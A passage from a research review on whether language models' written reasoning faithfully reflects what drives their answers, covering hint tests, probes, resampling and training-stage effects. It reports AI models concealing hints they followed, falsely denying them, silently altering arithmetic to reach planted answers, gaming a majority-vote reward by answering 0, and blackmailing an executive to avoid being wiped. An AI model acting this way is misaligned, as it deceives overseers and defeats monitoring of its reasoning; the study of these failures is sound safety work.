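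Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pre-trained a model on an artificial language so that they could check every step of its solutions. Each rule in the language replaces a string of letters with a single letter, or the reverse. If "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" reduces to "a" in two steps. They then used RL to reward the model only for correctly formatted solutions that ended in the right letter. The hardest problems needed more steps than the model had room to write, so it had to find shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step.

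The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, a model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps and only later combined them. When Abdulsalam and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, it also took shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including the bad ones, whereas RL also discourages steps that are common in failed attempts. The team found a similar improvement when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits.

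This is good evidence that RL can build strategies that the base model could not reach in practice. The strategies still consisted of steps learned in pre-training, and whether they appeared depended on how pre-training had presented those steps. They also made the written reasoning less complete, since one line now replaced several.

Other experiments also show that earlier training matters, but they differ on how much of it RL needs. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models needed a little exposure to an unusual kind of context in pre-training before they could reason well in it. With compute held fixed, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 per cent on hard, unfamiliar problems. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a model's pre-training loss predicted its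 performance after a given amount of RL, and RL worked faster in models pre-trained on more tokens. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL already improved results on GSM8K after 4 billion tokens of pre-training, a tiny fraction of what current models are trained on.

RL seems to build reasoning from skills the model learned earlier in training. This supports teaching those skills before RL, but models already learn many of them from ordinary text, and these experiments don't show that every passage needs a written thought beside it.

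### What a useful thought shows

Nearly all of these studies measure whether answers are correct, but better answers don't prove that the written reasoning produced them. For example, Abdulsalam and colleagues' fine-tuned model could reach the right answer letter through invalid steps.

RLP's reward is more informative than accuracy in one respect, because it includes an intervention. It compares the probability of the next token with and without the thought, keeping the text the same. If the probability of "However" rises from 0.20 to 0.50, reading the thought caused the increase (setting aside the slight lag between the two copies of the model). But the reward depends on the effect of the thought's whole string of tokens, regardless of why the string has that effect.

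Suppose the thought is "This result looks better than it is. However". The model may have inferred from the suspicion that a caveat was coming, or it may have repeated the last word it wrote. RLP gives a reward of 0.92 nats in either case. An experimenter could distinguish the two by replacing the suspicion with praise and keeping "However" at the end. If the probability stays at 0.50, the meaning of the suspicion did not affect the prediction. Writing more tokens also gives the model more computation before it predicts, which might help regardless of what the tokens mean. Ruling this out would require comparing the thought with an irrelevant one of the same length.

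Tang and colleagues found that a rewarded thought can contain little. As training with next-token rewards went on, their model's thoughts became shorter and settled into a few templates, which it used for very different texts. The model could predict about 48 per cent of the supposedly difficult tokens without thinking. With a thought, its accuracy was 29 per cent early in training and 55 per cent later, so most of the improvement came from thoughts no longer making its predictions worse. When the researchers changed the training to keep the thoughts long and varied, the final scores were slightly lower.

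Rewarding thoughts for improving prediction also does not favor good values. Suppose the next sentence of a swindler's letter promises a refund. The most useful thought is one in which the model plans the fraud and recognizes that the victim needs reassurance, and it gets a higher reward than a thought condemning the letter. A developer who wants the thoughts to be both useful and benevolent would have to add a second reward, which would conflict with the first on a text like this.

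## Testing whether stated reasoning governs action

RLP's reward compares a prediction made with a thought to the same prediction made without it. Tests of finished models apply the same idea to answers or actions. The experimenter changes the written reasoning, the prompt or the model's internal activity, then observes what the model does. Each test rules out only some of the ways reasoning can mislead, so a model can pass one and fail another.

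### Editing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for this work. They took a 175-billion-parameter assistant's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and changed it in four ways:

- Truncation: they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer already matches the final one, the remaining sentences made no difference to it.
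- Inserted errors: they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
- Filler: they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model only needed more tokens in which to compute.
- Paraphrase: they reworded the reasoning, in case its exact phrasing carried hidden information.

In one problem, 30 per cent of "Huhulians" own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2 per cent. When the experimenters changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent, showing that its answer depended on the text. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on such algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Filler did not improve accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that the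 reasoning helped that model only by giving it extra computation. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in its wording. But the model's reasoning averaged only four sentences, whereas current models often write thousands of tokens.

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is truncated, it did not need the rest of the text. An unchanged answer after an error is inserted is harder to interpret, because a capable model may notice the mistake and correct it. Cox and colleagues point out that a user would probably want the model to give the right answer anyway, though this counts as unfaithful on the test.

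A changed answer is also ambiguous. Cox and colleagues took questions that five small models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most a fifth of the answers changed. They then substituted mistaken reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, this changed more than half of every model's answers, even though written reasoning did the least for accuracy on that task. A model can evidently follow reasoning that it doesn't need, so the substitution test shows that text can influence the answer, but not that the model's own reasoning produced the original one.

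### Resampling a sentence

Another problem with these edits is that the model would often not have written the new text itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) have the model write the replacement. They cut a transcript just before a sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and compare the resulting actions with those that follow the original sentence.

They used this method on a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails showing that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will wipe the assistant at five o'clock. They collected 20 transcripts ending in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models.

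Removing a sentence once is often not enough, since a model may write the same idea again a few lines later. The team therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out, and counted how many attempts this took. To measure the idea's effect, they compared the distribution of actions $A$ with and without it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid \text{idea absent throughout}) \,\|\, p(A \mid \text{idea present})\,\big]$$

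This divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, and their effect was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For an action with two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a shift of roughly 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, had a larger effect.

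The experiment shows that the sentences expressing a wish to survive did little to bring about the blackmail of Kyle, although anyone reading the transcripts would naturally conclude that survival was the motive. It doesn't rule out that motive. The model had instructions to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails about the shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout, so a wish to survive could have influenced the action without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive.

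This is still a reason for caution about trying to strengthen good motives by rewarding a model for narrating them, because that works directly only if the narrated motive affects the action. Other thoughts did affect these models' actions. The team inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical considerations or alternative options at important points in the reasoning. Sentences written by people or copied from other transcripts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Similar sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Experiments with artificial edits may therefore have underestimated how much reasoning matters. This is also encouraging for anyone who wants written values to guide actions, although some of the inserted thoughts, such as pauses and questions, expressed no particular value.

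### When the answer is settled

Researchers can also look inside a model to see when it settles on an answer. Cox and colleagues, who found that small models had often done so before writing any reasoning, used a very simple probe, a tool that reads information from a model's internal activity. They recorded this activity at the last token of the prompt and averaged it separately over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

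$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly the more closely the activity on a new question points along $w$. The team measured how often the probe ranks a "yes" case above a "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored about 0.99 or higher on anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where the models had more to work out in writing.

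A probe may succeed by detecting something that accompanies the answer without causing it. To test for causation, Cox and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to its activity as it wrote. They compared this with equally strong pushes in random directions at right angles to $w$. Strong random pushes changed about half of the answers, as expected if the model were guessing between two options. Pushing along $w$ changed more, and the difference was greatest in the larger models. The steered models sometimes invented facts, as in the Lionel Messi example, and sometimes stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

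The direction therefore influences the answer. This result is weaker evidence that the answer was fixed in advance, because the push continued throughout the reasoning. Neither kind of push changed many answers in a reasoning model that the team also tested.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the much longer reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At points along each transcript, they compared a probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when forced to stop and choose. They also gave a second model the question and the text so far, and asked it whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

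On the broad MMLU exam, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well before it was clear from the text. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when it continues without disclosing that the model has already settled on an answer internally. They measured this by the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the text reader's accuracy grew during the reasoning, so a value near zero means that the two grew at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so that model's reasoning was partly performative even on hard questions.

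Stopping once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy, which means that much of the later text was unnecessary. But backtracking and other signs of a change of mind seemed at least partly genuine, because they occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also registered large shifts, although not reliably at the same moment.

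Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a finer test in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examining reasoning one step at a time across nine models and seven benchmarks. For each step, they checked whether the model internally gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps. Of the mismatches their detectors flagged, 58 per cent were steps written after the internal answer had stopped changing.

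These figures sound worse than they are, because a student who sees how a proof will end and then writes out the rest would also do badly on this measure. So would a model that works out an answer a few lines before stating it. Li and colleagues provide better evidence that much of the late text had little effect on the answer. When they replaced the text of such steps, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

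So far the model has only had to answer questions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model reasoned before every move. The researchers interrupted this reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a direction.

The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. On average, the model's preferred move changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The text contained an identifiable decision in 753 cases. In all but one, the preference had settled before the model wrote that decision, by a median of 523 tokens. The preference thus usually formed during the reasoning, but well before the model wrote its decision.

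Okcu and colleagues also transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another. The forced move then followed the transplanted text, whereas their direct changes to the model's internal activity gave only limited control. This is good causal evidence that reasoning can guide an action, though the action is a single step in a maze. In three examples, however, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still moved that way.

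### Planting a hint

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer and still omit another cause. An experimenter must know one of the causes to detect its omission, so a hint test adds one to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using prompts that nudged models towards a particular answer, for example with an expert's suggestion. The models often gave that answer without mentioning the nudge in their reasoning.

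In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied six types of hint to newer reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to the account by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Young then tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, as follows:

1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
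3. Count the hint as followed if the model's answer changes to the hinted one.
4. In those cases, have another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges that it relied on the hint.

The share of followed hints that the reasoning doesn't admit is the concealment rate. It varied considerably with the type of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Times followed | Concealment rate |
|---|---|---|
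| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 64.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 46.1% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 30.1% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 22.3% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 20.6% |

The models were thus more likely to admit using a stolen answer key than to admit deferring to a professor. Their overall concealment rates ranged from 10.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 60.3 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash, with no clear relationship to model size.

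These rates depend heavily on how the experimenter words the hints and scores the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 concealed about 25 per cent of the hints it followed in Young's test, compared with 61 per cent in Chen and colleagues'. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model and the scoring may also have differed. Models acknowledged the professor 97 per cent of the time under a second scoring method, which accepted certain phrases as an acknowledgement without further checks, but only 54 per cent under the stricter judge. Small differences between published concealment rates are therefore hard to interpret unless the same judge produced both.

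An admission in the reasoning may also never reach the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) looked for words related to the hint in 10,506 responses that gave the hinted answer. These words appeared in the reasoning but not the final reply in 55.4 per cent of responses, in both in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B used them in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time but in none of its 819 replies.

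Anyone monitoring only the replies would miss most of these influences. The figures are approximate, however, because the word list included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model could easily use for other reasons. The prompt also asked the model to select one answer but didn't ask it to explain its choice, so a short reply that doesn't mention the hint isn't necessarily an attempt to hide it.

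### Counting hidden influences

A low concealment rate can also give a misleading impression of how much a model hides. Suppose that two models each face 1,000 questions with a hint (the numbers are invented):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hints followed | 200 | 50 |
| Followed and not admitted | 86 | 30 |
| Concealment rate | 43% | 60% |
| Hidden influences per 1,000 questions | 86 | 30 |

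Model B has the worse concealment rate, but an overseer who reads all the reasoning would miss only 30 influences with B, compared with 86 with A. This is because the number of hidden influences also depends on how often a model follows hints in the first place:

$$\text{hidden influence rate} = \text{influence rate} \times \text{concealment rate}$$

For A, this is 0.20 × 0.43 = 0.086, and for B it is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. On these figures, someone choosing a model to rely on would prefer B. But when a hint did produce the answer, A's reasoning is more likely to reveal it.

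Even that advantage may come from which cases are compared. B did not follow 950 of the hints, and the 50 it followed may have been unusually subtle or attached to unusually hard questions. A fairer comparison of candour would use only the questions where both models followed the hint.

A developer could also lower a model's concealment rate without reducing the number of influences it hides. If A followed 200 more hints and admitted following each one, its rate would halve to 21.5 per cent, but it would still hide the same 86 influences.

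Young's results contain a similar case. Qwen3.5-27B concealed 31.7 per cent of the hints it followed, and Seed-1.6-Flash concealed 60.3 per cent. But Qwen followed hints about twice as often, so the two models concealed nearly the same number overall, roughly 14 and 13 per 100 hinted questions.

### Why omission is not proof of deceit

Calling an omission deceitful implies that the model had the information about its own reasons and withheld it. A hint test doesn't establish this, because the hint may have influenced the model in a way it couldn't report, or the model may have reported only some of its reasons.

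Macar and colleagues found evidence that a hint influences a model's reasoning gradually. They selected 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a 14-billion-parameter model substantially more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it continue. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually steady, with no single sentence responsible for it.

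The hint had apparently biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The biased reasoning still helped to produce the answer, and it may contain no single sentence that a monitor could identify as a lie.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning that the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the same with a hint. With $p$ for the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

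$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{through the reasoning} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The first adds the hint but keeps the original reasoning. The second keeps the original question but substitutes the reasoning the model wrote when it had the hint. With a professor's hint, the second effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even where the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

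They also argue that many omissions are just incomplete explanations. When models answered each question many times, the chance that at least one of 16 hint-following attempts mentioned the professor reached nearly 90 per cent for one model. This offers limited reassurance, because an overseer normally sees just one attempt, and a model that mentions a hint in only 13 per cent of its attempts will still mention it at least once in about 90 per cent of groups of 16. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention by the small models.

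*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier reports of reasoning models that used a hint to answer but denied seeing one. A false denial is stronger evidence of deceit than an omission, although the model could still be wrong about itself. To establish deceit, an experimenter would need to show that the model internally represented the hint as its reason when it wrote the denial.

An innocent omission can still be harmful. Macar and colleagues also studied how an 8-billion-parameter model decided whether to interview job candidates, changing only the name on the CV. The model's reasoning almost never mentions ethnicity or gender in such cases. But the names affected how often it made certain points, such as calling a candidate overqualified, and on average these differences statistically accounted for 77.5 per cent of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and white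 men. Comparing hundreds of transcripts revealed the bias, which would not be visible in a single one.

### Why disclosure is not proof of causation

A model can acknowledge a hint that made no difference to its answer. For example, it might write that it agrees with a professor who favours B when it would have chosen B anyway. Young's test excludes most such cases by requiring the answer to change. However, one run with the hint and one without it can differ for other reasons. Macar and colleagues ran each question 100 times under each condition, which gives much better evidence of a hint's effect.

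People may be especially likely to believe a disclosure that makes the speaker look bad. When models wrote about putting their survival above ethics, those sentences read like confessions, but removing them had almost no effect on the blackmail.

To test a disclosed reason, an experimenter therefore has to make two separate changes. Suppose the clinical trial agent writes that it will keep quiet because of Friday's deadline. It might report the data when the experimenter removes the deadline, yet still keep quiet when the experimenter leaves the deadline in place and resamples the sentence about it. The disclosure would then be accurate but would have played no part in the decision.

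Different tests of faithfulness can rank the same models differently, so a single test is not enough. A model can acknowledge a hint in its reasoning even if its answer depends little on that reasoning. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 per cent of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so 54.3 per cent of the time. But preventing the answer from drawing on the reasoning had a smaller effect on Qwen, so Qwen was less faithful by that measure.

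### Stated values, cited values and choices

Economists distinguish the preferences that people state from those revealed by their choices, a distinction that *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies to language models. With a reasoning model, the values it cites while deciding can be compared with both. (Even stated values depend on the question, as when Claude models gave different answers about what "Claude" and "you" believe.)

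*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* examines all three, using 4,941 everyday dilemmas and ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The model first rates whether advice to the person should encourage or discourage each value. It then gives advice in separate runs, either immediately or after writing out four steps of reasoning. Another model labels the values expressed in the reasoning and the advice.

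The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values on 500 of the dilemmas, with 1 as a perfect match. Random labels score about 0.3.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the newest model, was the only one whose match improved with reasoning. None of the changes was large compared with the distance from a perfect match. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It was more likely to keep security.

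That doesn't necessarily make the reasoning insincere. A good adviser may consider someone's desire for status and conclude that it shouldn't decide the matter. This method would record that as a value present in the reasoning but missing from the advice. The method also depends on a model's labels, which agreed with human labels substantially but far from perfectly.

The researchers then tried to align the advice with a target set of values. They had other models correct the reasoning and generated new advice from it, but this helped less than rewriting the advice itself. This suggests that the reasoning had limited control over the advice, although rewriting has an advantage because it directly changes the text being scored.

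*Knowing But Not Doing* replaces free-form advice with a choice between four actions in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit. Questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with these choices, with an average correlation of 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 human participants. People were only slightly more consistent than the models, and a difference this small is hard to interpret because each correlation covers just ten values.

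The models did understand the values. When asked which action best fitted a named value, four of the models answered correctly 88.7 per cent of the time. They did slightly worse when asked to choose as a person who strongly held that value.

*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) tests action more directly, using agents that operate software for a user. Putting a value in an agent's instructions made actions consistent with that value more likely, though the instruction may have shaped the reasoning and the actions separately. Some agents cited the value without acting on it. In one kind of case, an agent instructed to value universalism (concern for all people and for nature) invoked it in its reasoning and then clicked on discounts.

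## How each training stage changes faithfulness

Researchers can learn more about how each training stage affects faithfulness by running the same test on versions of a model saved at successive stages, or by changing one stage and comparing the results. Testing only the finished model doesn't show which part of its training made its reasoning faithful or unfaithful.

### One model at four stages

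In a July 2026 post, Dhoot reported running the same hint test on four public versions of Olmo 3: the base model and the models after SFT, preference optimisation and RL. The hint was a wrong answer in a block of metadata, next to a supposed success rate for the question. Dhoot chose 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that the base model could answer correctly at least half the time without a hint. Each version attempted every question 20 times, and another language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence.

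| Version | Follows the hint | Concealment rate | Typical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 10% | highest of the four | Repeats the question at great length |
| After SFT | nearly 20% | 43% | Finds the right answer, notices that the metadata disagrees, and gives in |
| After preference optimisation | slightly less than after SFT | above 50% | Adjusts the problem until the hinted answer seems right |
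| After RL | least of the four | about the same | Cites other metadata, such as the success rate |

The base model's high concealment rate is mostly an artefact of formatting. In 85 per cent of the cases counted as concealment, the model ran on for tens of thousands of characters without discussing the metadata. In another 9 per cent it gave its answer before reasoning, and in 6 per cent it wrote no reasoning at all. The fall in concealment after SFT was the largest change in the study, but it may show little except that SFT taught the model to reason, stop and then answer, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

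The change after preference optimisation is more informative, because both versions wrote orderly reasoning. The SFT model often admitted that it was abandoning its own answer. This self-doubt disappeared after preference optimisation. In 42 per cent of the cases that Dhoot describes, the model silently changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered the arithmetic to reach the hinted answer. In 63 per cent, it reinterpreted the question to make that answer correct. The model did both in some transcripts, and Claude estimated the shares. Reasoning before answering helped the other three versions resist the hint, by 8 to 13 percentage points, but it didn't help the preference-optimised version.

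RL left the concealment rate roughly unchanged and made the model harder to mislead. Dhoot calls the difference between the last two versions marginal, but also ranks the final model below the base model for following hints, which would put it under 10 per cent. If that ranking is right, the final model hid fewer influences than the SFT model despite its higher concealment rate. It would have hidden about 5 per 100 attempts (just over half of fewer than 10), compared with about 8 for the SFT model (43 per cent of nearly 20).

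Dhoot found a similar but noisier pattern on 60 GPQA questions. However, the results cover only one family of models, and each stage changed both the data and the objective. Preference optimisation with another developer's data could have the opposite effect to the one seen in Olmo 3. The base model may not be a clean baseline either, because Olmo 3's developers included reasoning traces in mid-training.

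### Why studies of RL disagree

According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, earlier work had inconsistent results on whether RL makes reasoning harder to monitor. Two studies from 2026 show how such inconsistencies can arise.

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about counting and spatial relations in images. They rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose, but its reasoning generally became less consistent with its answers, even on ordinary questions with no misleading text. The results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

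One measure of faithfulness is whether a response's answer matches the conclusion of its reasoning. Researchers who use it acknowledge that a match doesn't show what caused the answer. The measure is more useful for detecting failures. If the reasoning concludes that the left side of a car faces the camera and the model then answers "right", the stated conclusion did not decide the answer.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, got more encouraging results with two text models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They planted hints and had a monitor read the reasoning to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score is

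$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true-positive rate} \times \text{true-negative rate}$$

If the monitor detects 80 per cent of the real influences and correctly rules out influence in 90 per cent of the other cases, the score is 0.72. A model can't score well by saying the hint influenced it every time, because the true-negative rate would fall sharply. The table shows how the score changed during RL on different kinds of data, averaged over the two models.

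| RL training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds mixed | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are slightly overstated, because each is the best score at any point in the first 300 steps. Monitorability also fell in some cases. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained only on science, it became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code. The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after RL on easy mathematics problems, but only 0.21 after RL on hard ones.

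One of their experiments varied when models saw instruction-following tasks during RL. They trained models on the other three kinds of data for 600 steps, then on instruction-following tasks alone for another 600. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.64, about the same as with all four kinds mixed throughout (0.63). The smaller model peaked at 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the mixture. Adding the instruction-following tasks late thus worked at least as well as mixing them in throughout, though the models that got them late also trained for 400 steps longer.

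It is less clear that the written reasoning gained any control over the answers. Xiong and colleagues examined attention, which indicates how much a model draws on each part of the text as it writes. Versions with higher monitorability attended more to the prompt, but they generally attended less to the reasoning when writing their answers. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", in which the reasoning mentions a hint but the answer comes straight from the prompt. Attention is only weak evidence about causes. Xiong and colleagues also replaced the conclusion at the end of the reasoning, and the larger model's answer was more likely to follow the replacement in versions that scored well on monitorability. This link was less consistent in the smaller model.

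Both studies can be right, because one measures whether the reasoning reveals a hint and the other measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning. A model could come to mention a hint, such as a professor's opinion, more often while also giving more answers that contradict its reasoning.

The training questions probably matter as well. Many questions about images need little written reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of five existing open models, accuracy usually changed by less than about 2 points. If a model can get the answer directly from the image, RL that rewards only the answer provides little incentive for its written reasoning to be consistent with that answer.

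Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this idea with an intervention. They cut a model's reasoning short after each token and forced it to answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability of its eventual answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$. The causal importance of the reasoning is

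$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means that the model was already about as likely to give its answer before it had written anything.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on 40 tasks, such as geometry problems, small sudokus and matrix operations. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and 18 finished below 0.1. The researchers also trained other copies to answer directly, with no reasoning. The direct models did slightly better, by 5 points on average, on tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and uninformative. On the remaining tasks, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

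RL strengthened the link between reasoning and answer mainly where the model needed the reasoning to get the reward. On matrix operations, by contrast, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. This is some of the best support for the view that the training objective matters more than the stage.

### Reasoning traces before RL

The models also differed in their training before RL. Xiong and colleagues used models that had already had supervised training on long reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used ordinary instruction-tuned models. This could explain part of the disagreement, because Yu and colleagues found that training on a few reasoning traces before RL can reverse RL's effect.

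They took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to explain its solutions as if to a student. They fine-tuned the Qwen model on the explanations without the final answers, then ran the same RL as before. Without this preparation, causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during RL. With 2 or 8 explanations it rose to between 0.18 and 0.28, and with 64 or 512 it reached about 0.4. With the larger sets, accuracy also rose, from about 30 per cent to between 50 and 63 per cent.

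Yu and colleagues also measured whether the reasoning was sufficient. They deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to infer it, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning passed if the two inferred answers matched, since the question then added nothing the reader needed. With 512 explanations, about 75 per cent of the reasoning passed, compared with less than 10 per cent with no explanations.

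After the fine-tuning, the model wrote out each intermediate matrix instead of restating the task. It could use those matrices to reach the answer, which it couldn't do with a vague plan. So the timing of reasoning data matters in at least one respect, because RL can reinforce the use of written steps only if the model sometimes writes useful ones. But the fine-tuning used very little data and came late in training, so the result doesn't suggest that a model must see such steps during pre-training.

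Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, varied pre-training to find out why RL with poor feedback helps some models and not others. Trained on only eight mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model came close to its highest reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen model specialised in mathematics took 302. But Llama had apparently memorised the answers, since it improved much less on new problems and many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them.

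In this study, a response is faithful if its reasoning is logically consistent with its answer and sufficient to justify it. A language model labels each response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, whether or not the answer is correct. This measures the quality of the justification but does not directly show what caused the answer. Different judges agreed reasonably well, but each estimate comes from only eight problems, with 16 responses to each.

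In the main experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained one copy of Llama's base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, using the ordinary pre-training loss, and left another copy unchanged. They then fine-tuned both on the same 43,500 problems, using either long reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Finally, they applied RL with one of three kinds of weak feedback: eight problems, labels that were wrong 70 per cent of the time, or a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers.

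| | Fine-tuned on solutions only | Fine-tuned on reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary base model** | RL gave no improvement, or made the model worse | Modest gains with eight problems or majority voting |
| **With extra mathematical pre-training** | Modest gains, only with wrong labels | The largest gains with all three kinds of feedback |

Fine-tuning on traces also raised the share of aligned responses, and the version with both kinds of training scored highest. Continued pre-training therefore increased the benefit of the traces but couldn't replace them, even though it used about 50 times as many tokens. A model seems to learn to justify its answers from text that explains answers at length, and additional web pages about mathematics don't have the same effect.

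The traces always came in fine-tuning, so this isn't quite a comparison of early and late reasoning. The extra pre-training text was ordinary mathematical writing, without the thoughts that Westerberg or Ishibashi and colleagues would insert. Putting the traces into the 52 billion tokens might have worked as well as fine-tuning on them, or better. Long traces also have more room for a complete argument than short solutions, which may explain some of the difference in the judge's labels.

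In the same study, rewarding a Qwen model by majority vote separated its reasoning from its answers. The model learned that its answers would always agree if it gave the same one to every question. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

### Written steps from the start of training

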